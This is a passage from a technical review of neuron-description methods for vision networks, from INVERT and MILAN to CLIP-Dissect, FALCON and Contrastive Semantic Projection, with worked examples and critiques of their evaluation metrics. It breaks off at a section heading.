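La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic when they considered all five bands, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. A unit with five formulas also has more chances to include an unrelated concept than a unit with one.

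### Ranking images with INVERT

Formulas scored by IoU still require outlined concepts. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, adds that Compositional Explanations applies mainly to convolutional units. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, presented a method called INVERT that needs only labels for whole images and works for any unit that gives one number per image. It also has no activation threshold. Its score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which one can calculate by comparing pairs of images:

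AUC is the share of image pairs in which an image that has the concept activates the unit more than an image that lacks it.

A concept unrelated to the unit would get about 0.5, and a perfect match would get 1.

Bykov and colleagues mostly used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. They added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from WordNet, a database of word meanings. INVERT searches these 1,473 labels and their combinations with the same kind of beam search as Compositional Explanations, but it is faster because each image has a single yes or no per concept instead of a mask.

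In the invented example, every dog image activates the unit more than every other image, so "dog" has an AUC of 1. Cat images rank above the 800 images with neither animal but below the 100 dog images, so "cat" has an AUC of 800/900, or 0.89. "Dog OR cat" also has an AUC of 1, because all 200 animal images rank above everything else. AUC can't distinguish "dog" from "dog OR cat", and neither label shows that dogs activate the unit more. Oikarinen and colleagues later tested many scores on labels that were deliberately too narrow or too broad, and concluded that AUC isn't reliable on its own.

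Real rankings are less tidy than this invented one. If a few cats ranked below some of the other images, "dog" would have the highest AUC. Bykov and colleagues found that a single class usually had the highest AUC on ImageNet, so they let the user set a minimum share of images that the description must cover. With a minimum of 15% in the invented example, "dog" covers too few images and "dog OR cat" is chosen.

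The researcher controls how general INVERT's description of a unit is by setting the minimum share of images that the formula must cover. For one vehicle unit in a ResNet-18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 0.5%, INVERT gave a formula for recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it gave one for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

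AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney U test, so INVERT can attach a p-value to a description, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the concept had no connection with the activations. In one example, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels for the same unit were all below 0.005. Network Dissection has no comparable test for whether an IoU of 0.05 could be due to chance.

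The significance test has two weaknesses here. First, it assumes that someone chose the concept before looking at the activations, whereas INVERT uses the activations to choose the best of many concepts. Even if a unit's activations were random, about 74 of the 1,473 single labels would pass at the usual 5% level. This matters little for a high score, since an AUC of 0.9 for a class with 50 images is far higher than chance would produce. Second, a large category can pass with a tiny effect. For a category that covers 5,000 of the 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.51 is significant, even though the label would be almost useless as a description.

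Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on neurons with known answers, the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, each of which represents one class. INVERT found the correct class for 73%, 82% and 87% of them, compared with 19% or 20% for Network Dissection. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because it had to use masks made from bounding boxes for neurons that have no activation map. It was also easy for INVERT, because training pushes an output neuron, unlike a hidden unit, to rank images of its class above the rest. INVERT nevertheless remains a standard baseline, and Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compared their newer method with it in *LINE*.

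### Weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, strengthened the case for describing weaker activations by measuring how much these affect the network. They removed each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of the channel's total effect, on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strong activations have more effect than average ones, but they are too rare to account for most of what a channel does.

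Their method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a sum of concepts with weights:

s(x) = w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + …

Here each c(x) is the probability that a concept is present in image x, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The method averages each activation map over the image. In the invented example, an animal fills a fifth of its image, so activations of 10 and 4 become averages of 2 and 0.8. The description is then "2 × dog + 0.8 × cat", which includes both animals and the relative strength of the neuron's response to each.

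Oikarinen and Weng found a unit in a ResNet-50 that responded most strongly to snow and skiing, with large weights on "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". It also responded, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which methods that used only the top activations missed. Photographs of sled dogs might explain why one unit responds to both.

The researchers split the probing dataset into 70% of images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted the weights by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual activations, plus a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. This still left too many concepts for a readable description, so they added a second search. It takes the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, tries adding each one to the description, and keeps the one that most improves the correlation with the actual activations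 on the validation images. The search ends when no concept raises the correlation by more than 0.02 or when the description has ten concepts. Finally, the method refits the weights of the chosen concepts without the penalty.

For the invented unit, "dog" alone has a correlation of 0.92 with the activations, and "dog OR cat" has 0.90. The weighted sum has a correlation of 1, so the search keeps "cat". If cats activated the unit only a tenth as strongly as dogs, "dog" alone would have a correlation of 0.995 and the search would leave "cat" out. The descriptions for the last block of layers in the ResNet-50 contained four or five concepts on average, while those for two vision transformers contained fewer than two.

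Oikarinen and Weng tried two sources of concept labels. One version uses the dataset's own labels, plus broader categories. The other uses SigLIP to estimate whether each of 8,438 concepts is present in an image. These concepts come from the class names, the Broden labels and a list of common nouns. They first adjusted SigLIP's probabilities using ImageNet images with known labels, to bring them closer to human judgements.

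They scored the descriptions by simulation, a method borrowed from work on language models, where a second model predicts a unit's activations from its description alone. They used a different, larger SigLIP model to estimate the probability that each concept in the description was present in each of the 10,000 test images, then used the description's weights to convert these probabilities into predicted activations. For the ResNet-50, the mean correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.29 with dataset labels and 0.38 with SigLIP labels, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection. Predictions with a correlation of 0.38 explain only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activations.

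The SigLIP labels score higher partly because of the simulator used to judge them, since related models may make the same mistakes about a concept. With CLIP as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.25 for dataset labels and 0.30 for SigLIP labels, which halved the gap. Some dataset labels are also obscure, such as "leporid" for the family that includes rabbits, and a simulator may not recognize them.

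In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the unit's real activation with the simulated one while the network was running. A score of 0 means the simulation is no better than always using the unit's average activation, and 1 means it reproduces the network's losses exactly. Dataset labels scored 0.04 and SigLIP labels 0.07. They think that both the descriptions and the simulator could improve, but that much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple description.

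### Longer descriptions and overfitting

Allowing longer formulas is unlikely to lower the score on the images used in the search, because shorter formulas are still available. So the rise in mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 doesn't show by itself that the extra concepts describe the units. A low IoU is also easy to raise by adding concepts with OR. At an IoU of 0.06, adding a concept that doesn't overlap with the others raises the IoU if more than about 6% of the concept's area lies in the unit's active region, even if the unit is inactive on the other 94%.

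Longer formulas raised IoU but did little to improve other measures. La Rosa and colleagues found that three-concept formulas raised the mean IoU in a ResNet-18 from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's active area that lay on the described concepts rose only from 14% to 15%. They warn that longer formulas can artificially inflate IoU. Bykov and colleagues scored the same kind of formulas by AUC, and the mean fell slightly, from 0.84 with one concept to 0.82 with three. This drop is small compared with the differences between units, but AUC shows no sign of the improvement seen in IoU.

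INVERT's formulas look worse in this respect. On the same scene photographs, its mean AUC rose from 0.90 with one concept to 0.997 with two, but the mean IoU of the two-concept formulas was 0.002. This is probably because a scene photograph has many labels, so "A AND B" can apply to only a few images that happen to activate the unit strongly. A formula that applied only to the top-activating image would have a perfect AUC. The risk is lower with ImageNet's class labels, because each image belongs to only one class. Requiring a formula to apply to a minimum share of images also reduces the risk.

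Mu and Andreas also argue for long formulas on the grounds that units rarely share them. With single concepts, many units share a label, and 15 of the 512 units are labelled "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belong to only one unit, and with ten concepts all of them do. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. But with hundreds of millions of formulas available, two units would rarely get the same one even if the later concepts fitted chance patterns in the dataset. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since untrained networks repeatedly produced the same few colour formulas. A formula could still begin with a real concept and end with several that fit only by chance.

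The best evidence that some extra length is justified comes from Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng scored on images they hadn't used for fitting. In one comparison, they skipped the second search and took the four or five concepts with the highest weights. Adding the fifth concept raised the mean correlation on the test images from 0.296 to 0.314 with dataset labels, and from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP labels. A concept that only fitted chance features of the training images wouldn't have helped on new ones, so five concepts describe a typical unit in this layer better than four. The ten-concept formulas need the same kind of test, in which each formula is found on half of the images and its IoU is measured on the other half.

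Splitting the images into one set for choosing a label and another for testing it guards only against chance patterns in the sample. Using the ordinary ImageNet images, INVERT labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with random Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. No split of the original images could have produced that label, because ImageNet has no class for watermarks.

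## MILAN and descriptions in free text, 2022

Formulas and weighted sums are built from a predefined list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"), a method that generates a phrase or short sentence for each unit without using such a list.

"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features", the paper that introduced MILAN, argues that a fixed list of concepts leaves many units without a label and can't reveal anything its makers didn't expect. People who inspected units by hand had found some that respond to orientation, lighting or spatial relations, which lists of objects and materials leave out. One unit in a scene classifier activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Logical formulas can't express this well, because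 no combination of AND, OR and NOT means "near".

MILAN's descriptions include "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" and "splashes of water". Free text can also list unrelated things, which helps describe polysemantic units. For one unit, MILAN generated "animals, vehicles, and vases".

### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most. A mask on each image highlights the region where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. The description depends only on these 15 regions, which I'll call E in the formulas below.

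A captioning model then estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions with the text d. Hernandez and colleagues adapted it from Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that describes single images. In their version, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet processes each image, and the mask selects the parts of its activation maps that lie in the highlighted region. This gives one list of numbers per image, which combines early layers, which carry details such as colour, with later layers, which carry more of the overall content. A second network takes all 15 lists and generates a description word by word.

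A small language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write the description d regardless of which unit they were describing. It learned only from people's descriptions of units, so a phrase that is common in everyday English can still have a low probability.

The captioning model alone would favour whatever people are most likely to write, which is often accurate but vague. For example, one AlexNet unit responds to text on screens, but the human description was just "text". MILAN therefore chooses the text with the highest value of

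score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d).

If λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the text and the regions. It measures how much more likely the text is for these regions than for units in general. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2. Some invented probabilities for the screen unit show why:

| Text | Probability for these regions | Probability for any unit | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
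|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | **−1.52** | 1.61 |
| "text on screens" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | −2.81 | **−1.29** | 4.79 |
| "screens text letter" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | **−5.99** | 6.91 |

With λ = 0, the score depends only on the captioning model, and "text" scores highest. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting the second term raises every score, and it raises the scores of rare texts most. At λ = 0.2, this puts "text on screens" ahead of "text". At λ = 1, the garbled phrase scores highest because people almost never write it about any unit. Hernandez and colleagues similarly found that the full subtraction produced clumsy texts, because it penalises common words such as "the". Besides lowering λ, they applied the score only to 50 candidates that a beam search had found to be probable under the captioning model. The garbled phrase would be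 unlikely to be among those candidates.

A small λ also limits how far MILAN can favour specific descriptions. In the example, "text on screens" is 40 times rarer than "text" for units in general, but at λ = 0.2 this only compensates for it being about half as likely as "text" for these regions. If the probability of "text on screens" for these regions were 0.04 instead of 0.06, MILAN would choose "text".

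The second term rewards a phrase for being rare in human descriptions, but it contains no evidence about images that leave the unit inactive. As with the pet unit, the top-activating images alone aren't enough to determine how broad the description should be. MILAN doesn't check whether text on paper also activates the screen unit.

### The MILANNOTATIONS dataset

Both models need examples of people describing what several image regions have in common. Captions in existing datasets each describe one whole image, so Hernandez and colleagues collected their own dataset, called MILANNOTATIONS. It covers 20,272 units from seven networks, including BigGAN, which generates images, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Some of the networks were trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

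| Network | Trained on | Units | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described each unit, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions. (The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, lists 17,000 units and nearly 60,000 descriptions, but three descriptions per unit would total only 51,000.) After passing a short test, workers saw a unit's 15 images with the active regions highlighted and summarised everything inside those regions in one sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. Workers in the 2014 study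 of scene networks had also marked the images that didn't fit their description. The MILAN workers didn't, so the dataset doesn't record how well each description fits its images.

The last column of the table shows the average BERTScore between descriptions of the same unit. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then measures how close the matches are, with identical texts scoring 1.

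These scores are low, but people can agree about a unit and still choose different words. For one AlexNet unit, the three descriptions were "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another, they were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The second unit's descriptions have few words in common, but all three could be true of the same 15 images.

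### Tests on unseen units and networks

Since MILAN learns from descriptions of particular networks, Hernandez and colleagues had to check that it also works on others. In the easiest test, they trained it on 90% of a network's units and compared its descriptions of the other 10% with the human ones. The BERTScore ranged from 0.28 for the ResNet-152 trained on scenes to 0.52 for the BigGAN trained on scenes. In the harder tests, the networks differed in architecture, training images or task:

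| Trained on units from | Tested on units from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

Most scores were lower than on the easiest test, but not drastically. The result for DINO is the most encouraging, because DINO is a vision transformer, which differs a lot from the convolutional networks MILAN learned from.

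The differences between directions are harder to interpret. MILAN transferred better from ResNet-152 to AlexNet than the other way round, but it also had three times as many units to learn from when trained on ResNet-152. Hernandez and colleagues report that MILAN also transferred better from classifiers to BigGAN than in reverse. The amount of training data was similar in both directions. However, BigGAN's units also had the highest scores in the easiest test, so they may just be easier to describe.

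They also compared MILAN with earlier methods on four classifiers, training MILAN on the other six networks each time. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and Compositional Explanations between 0.01 and 0.03. This measure penalizes logical formulas, since "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" doesn't resemble a sentence a person would write, even if it fits the unit.

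MILAN's own captioning model without the second term is a fairer comparison. It scored between 0.27 and 0.34, and adding the term raised the score on all four networks by 0.01 to 0.08.

MILAN described some units incorrectly. It described one as "noodle dishes" although the top-activating images included brass instruments. It described another as "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life", and a third as "athletes" when the unit responded to the crowd around them. Hernandez and colleagues call these tests a "sanity check" of the two models and don't treat them as direct evidence that the descriptions are useful.

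In all six networks used in the easiest test, MILAN's descriptions matched the annotators' more closely than the annotators' matched each other. For the BigGAN trained on scenes, the scores were 0.52 for MILAN and 0.24 between annotators. This doesn't mean that MILAN describes units better than people do, because a short, typical phrase can be closer to three varied descriptions than they are to one another. If the score counts only the closest of the three, MILAN's score would be higher still. Over all the tests, MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 and used about 4,600.

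### "Depictions"

Other researchers also used MILANNOTATIONS to compare methods. *DeViL* (2023) presents a method that translates a network's internal features into text. It reports average BERTScores of 0.382 for this method, 0.381 for the ordinary captioning model ClipCap, and 0.362 for MILAN.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found a reason to distrust such comparisons. They had developed Describe-and-Dissect, another method that writes free text, and tested it on 103 randomly chosen units from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. To avoid the noisiest annotations, they used only units for which two of the three descriptions were similar. They compared each method's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore and the cosine similarity from two text models, CLIP and mpnet. They also tried giving every unit the same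 description, "depictions":

| Description | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "Depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Annotators compared with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

(CLIP-Dissect chooses labels with an image–text model. These BERTScores are much higher than those of Hernandez and colleagues, probably because one team rescaled the score and the other didn't.)

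Averaged over the four layers tested, "depictions" beat every method on all three measures, though in the last layer Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher on CLIP similarity and BERTScore. Among the three real methods, Describe-and-Dissect ranks first on two measures and last on the other.

A constant description can score best because it only has to be moderately similar to every annotation. If three annotations point at right angles to one another in a text model's space, the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. A text that points midway between them has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each. It matches each annotation better than the other two do, even if it describes nothing in the images. Bai and colleagues think this happened because the annotations for a unit often differ so much that the most generic text is the closest to all of them.

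They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on MILANNOTATIONS to evaluate descriptions. I think this is right for any comparison based on text similarity. A score below that of "depictions" is no evidence that a method has identified anything about a particular unit, and a lead as small as *DeViL*'s 0.001 over ClipCap means very little. But the result doesn't show that most of the annotations are false, though Bai and colleagues judged many of them inaccurate. Descriptions like those of the whiskers and radiating lines would get low similarity scores even if they were all true. A person who looked at the images could still use the annotations to judge whether a new description fits.

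The finding also weakens MILAN's test results, which rely on the same dataset and the same kind of score. Hernandez and colleagues didn't test a constant description as a baseline, so we don't know how a generic phrase would have compared with MILAN's scores of 0.31 to 0.38. The improvement from the second term is harder to dismiss. If the score favours generic texts, adding a term that favours specific ones should have lowered it, but the score rose on all four networks.

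Both models in the published version of MILAN were trained on MILANNOTATIONS, though the two probabilities in its objective could come from better models trained on better data. Bai and colleagues suspect that training on these annotations is why many of MILAN's descriptions are generic. *CoSy* adds that the need for such a dataset limits MILAN on tasks that the dataset doesn't cover.

Tests that don't compare texts avoid the problem. In one, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find units that responded to written words. Removing those units made a classifier more accurate on images with misleading labels written on them.

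## Labels chosen by image–text models, 2022 to 2026

MILAN had to be trained on people's descriptions of units, but CLIP can compare a unit's images with any list of words without further training. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used CLIP to label units without annotators or labelled images, and several later methods build on this idea.

### CLIP-Dissect

The method needs a network to study, a probing dataset of images and a set of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as the concepts. The images need no labels, so a researcher can change the images and the words independently.

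First, CLIP turns each image x and each concept word t into a vector, and the method takes the dot product of the two vectors as their similarity P(x, t). These similarities form a table with one row per image and one column per concept, and the same table is used for all units. Second, the method runs the images through the network and averages the unit's activation map for each image, which gives one activation per image. Third, it compares this list of activations with each column of the table and returns the concept whose column matches best.

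The comparison in the third step uses soft WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information. MILAN's score has the same form, but MILAN trains two models to estimate its probabilities, while CLIP-Dissect computes them from the table. It first converts each row into shares that add up to 1 over all concepts:

p(t | x) = e^(10·P(x, t)) / (the sum of e^(10·P) over all concepts for image x).

The method then has to decide which images count as the unit's examples. A fixed number may be too many for one unit and too few for another, so each image gets a probability q(x) of being an example. This is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The score of a concept is

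score(t) = Σ log(1 + q(x)·(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ·log p(t),

where the sum runs over the probing dataset and λ is 1. If q(x) is 1, the image contributes log p(t | x). If q(x) is 0, it contributes log 1, which is zero. The last term, p(t), measures how well the concept fits the units of this layer in general. To get it, the method multiplies the factors inside the logarithm over all images, does this for every unit in the layer, and averages the results.

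In an invented example, the concept set contains only "dog" and "grass", the probing dataset has four photographs, and the values of q are simplified:

| Image | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "grass" | p(dog) | p(grass) | Activation | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Empty lawn | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.1 |
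| Street | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

For "dog", the four factors are 0.59, 0.84, 0.92 and 1, and their product is 0.46. For "grass", they are 0.51, 0.36, 0.98 and 1, and their product is 0.18. If the average over the layer's units is 0.30 for both concepts, the score is log(0.46/0.30) ≈ 0.4 for "dog" and log(0.18/0.30) ≈ −0.5 for "grass". The unit gets the label "dog", mainly because of the sofa photograph, since the dog on the lawn fits both words almost equally well.

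Now suppose many other units in the layer also respond to dogs, so the averages are 0.45 for "dog" and 0.15 for "grass". The scores become about 0.0 and 0.2, and the same unit gets the label "grass". The last term is meant to stop vague words from being chosen for every unit, but it also makes a unit's label depend on the other units in the layer.

The street photograph doesn't affect the products, and in the real method neither does any image outside the top 100. Within the top 100, 20,000 words share the probability, so p(t | x) is usually so small that the first image influences the choice of concept about 15 times as much as the hundredth. Like MILAN, CLIP-Dissect therefore has difficulty with labels that are too broad.

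### Tests on units with a known label

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final-layer units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set, scoring with soft WPMI gave the exact name for 95.0% of the units. A version that used a fixed set of 28 top-activating images reached 87.0%, and cosine similarity between a unit's activations and each concept's image–text similarity scores reached only 15.9%. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit strongly.

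A concept set of common English words often lacks the exact class name, so the CLIP-Dissect paper used a text model, mpnet, to measure how similar each label was to the class name. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.42 with 3,000, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. On a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the 267 classes that Broden also contains and Network Dissection named 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels.

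Final-layer units are easier to label than hidden ones, as in the test of INVERT. CLIP also recognises ImageNet's classes well, and the researchers chose the fixed-set version's settings based on results for the same final-layer units. They also rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen hidden units and found that 65.5% on average were a good match.

The network's weights provide another check on the hidden units' labels, because CLIP-Dissect doesn't use them. If a hidden unit strongly supports a class, its label should resemble the class name. Over all two million weights into the final layer of the ResNet-50, the correlation between the weight and the similarity of the label to the class name was 0.12. Among the 50,000 largest weights, it was 0.26. Random labels wouldn't produce these correlations, but correlations of this size are only weak evidence about any one label.

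CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor, while MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours and Compositional Explanations more than 14 hours.

Oikarinen and Weng replaced the probing dataset with CIFAR-100, a set of small images that contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP places those pictures slightly closer to "heron" than to the other candidates. We know that the labels for these units are right, but a hidden unit could be labeled "heron" in the same way without ever having been tested on a picture of one.

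### FALCON and contrastive images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. FALCON uses images that do not activate a unit. They mostly studied the last layer of networks trained without class labels.

For each unit, FALCON collects the images that activate the unit above a threshold and crops each one to the region most important for that activation. CLIP then finds the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. FALCON extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions. A word's score for one image is the highest similarity among the captions that contain it, or zero if none does, and its final score is the average over the images.

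One unit in a ResNet-18 responds to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). "White" and "dog" describe the images accurately, but they would also fit a white poodle, which may not activate the unit.

To remove such words, FALCON looks for contrastive images, which resemble the top-activating ones but activate the unit only weakly. An image qualifies if it meets two conditions:

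- The unit's activation is below its average over the dataset.
- The activations of all the other units in the layer are close to their average over the top-activating images (a dot product of at least 0.7).

FALCON also extracts words from the contrastive images and deletes them from the unit's list. In the example, this removes "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". These images serve the same purpose as the bear and the monkey did for the pet unit, except that FALCON searches for them.

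Deleting a word is a crude way to use this evidence. Every komondor is a dog, so "dog" is too broad rather than false, and deleting it would make the label less helpful to a reader who doesn't know the breed. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that a word can be partly relevant, and that removing it altogether may make the description less accurate.

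Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON on 115 units by showing people the highly and weakly activating images and asking which set of words best described the first group but not the second. People chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The question favours FALCON because, of the three methods, only FALCON chooses words to separate those two groups. In another study, which didn't compare methods, people judged 84% of FALCON's six highest-ranked words relevant.

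FALCON can describe only units that have more than ten images above its activation threshold, which is about 20% of units. The rest may still be meaningful, since the threshold is a choice and a unit that responds to something rare in the probing dataset would be excluded regardless of its meaning. *CoSy* reports that the original settings leave fewer than 50 units to describe.

A unit that passes the threshold can still be hard to describe. In a ResNet-50 trained without labels, one unit that passed responded to both rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and coral. Images that strongly activated both units showed only morel-like textures. Kalibhat and colleagues concluded that groups of units are often easier to describe than single ones, and FALCON searches for such groups. But requiring images to activate two units instead of one usually leaves a smaller, more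 uniform set. The morel result therefore shows that the combination has a clear description, but does not show whether the network uses it as a unit of its own.

### Thresholds, masks and averages

*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) still uses CLIP to compare images with concepts but allows several labels per unit. It averages the cosine similarity between a concept and the unit's top-activating images, then subtracts the similarity between those images and a bare template such as "a photo of". It keeps every concept whose score exceeds a set fraction of the highest.

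For a given unit, the subtraction lowers every concept's score by the same amount, so it changes how many concepts pass the cut-off but not which one ranks first. Suppose two concepts have average similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, the template has 0.20, and the cut-off is 90% of the top score. Without the subtraction, the cut-off is 0.27 and both concepts pass. With it, the scores are 0.10 and 0.08, the cut-off is 0.09, and only the first passes. CLIP similarities tend to lie in a narrow range, so without a correction like this, far too many concepts would pass a relative cut-off.

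CLIP-Dissect compares whole images with words and ignores where the unit is active, which Oikarinen and Weng consider its main limitation. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by masking images to highlight the regions that matter to the unit. This should keep a unit that responds to a dog's collar from being labelled "dog". FALCON crops images for a similar purpose.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent the unit itself as a point in the image–text model's space. The embedding of a unit is the mean of the embeddings of its K top-activating images:

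ϑ = (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_K)) / K,

where φ(x) is the vector the image–text model gives for image x. The label is the text whose vector has the highest dot product with ϑ. Once every unit has such a vector, one can also search for units by typing a text, or compare units from different networks, which makes the embedding useful for auditing a model.

The dot product of a text vector with the mean of several image vectors equals the mean of the individual dot products. SemanticLens and WWW therefore score a text by the same average similarity, apart from WWW's constant, and would choose the same top label from the same images and texts. The average also reflects anything the images happen to have in common. If a unit responds to ships and cars, the mean lies between the two groups, and the nearest text may be "vehicle" or a label that fits neither.

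The mean gives every image equal weight, so weak examples dilute it. Bouanani and colleagues increased the number of images from 30 to 100 and generated new pictures from the resulting labels. In a ResNet-50, the average activation on these pictures fell by 14% for SemanticLens and by 5% for CLIP-Dissect, which gives lower-ranked images less weight.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues extended SemanticLens with contrastive images in April 2026. Their main example is a unit that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so many of the top-activating images show a cat, and a method that uses only those images may label the unit "cat".

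For each top-activating image x⁺, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) finds a partner x⁻. This is the image most similar to x⁺ in CLIP's space among all images that activate the unit less than average. For a cat in a carton, the partner might be a cat on a carpet. CSP then removes from the first vector what it shares with the second:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ·⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩·φ(x⁻).

Both vectors have length 1, and the angle brackets stand for their dot product. Setting γ to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to 1 removes everything in the direction of the partner's vector, so the result is at right angles to it.

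A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let "carton" be the vector (1, 0) and "cat" the vector (0, 1). The cat in the carton has the vector (0.6, 0.8), because the cat is more prominent, and the cat on the carpet has the vector (0, 1). The dot product of the vectors for the two cats is 0.8.

| γ | Remaining vector | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | **0.8** |
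| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | **0.6** | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | **0.6** | 0 |

CSP combines the results for all pairs, gives more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the text with the highest dot product. Unlike FALCON, it can reduce a shared concept without deleting it.

But a unit might respond only to cats in cartons and not to empty cartons. The partners would again be cats without cartons, so CSP would again move towards "carton". Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Telling the two units apart requires testing them on an image of an empty carton, and CSP does not guarantee that the pairs include one.

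The researchers also used contrastive images to generate candidate labels. They showed an image-reading language model a grid of nine top-activating images and a grid of their contrastive partners, and asked for three concepts present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second. For 200 features of a sparse autoencoder, the model produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when it saw only the top-activating images. For one feature, the top-activating images showed women in various settings and their partners showed mostly men. Given both grids, the model proposed labels about women rather than about what the people were doing.

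### How well the projection works

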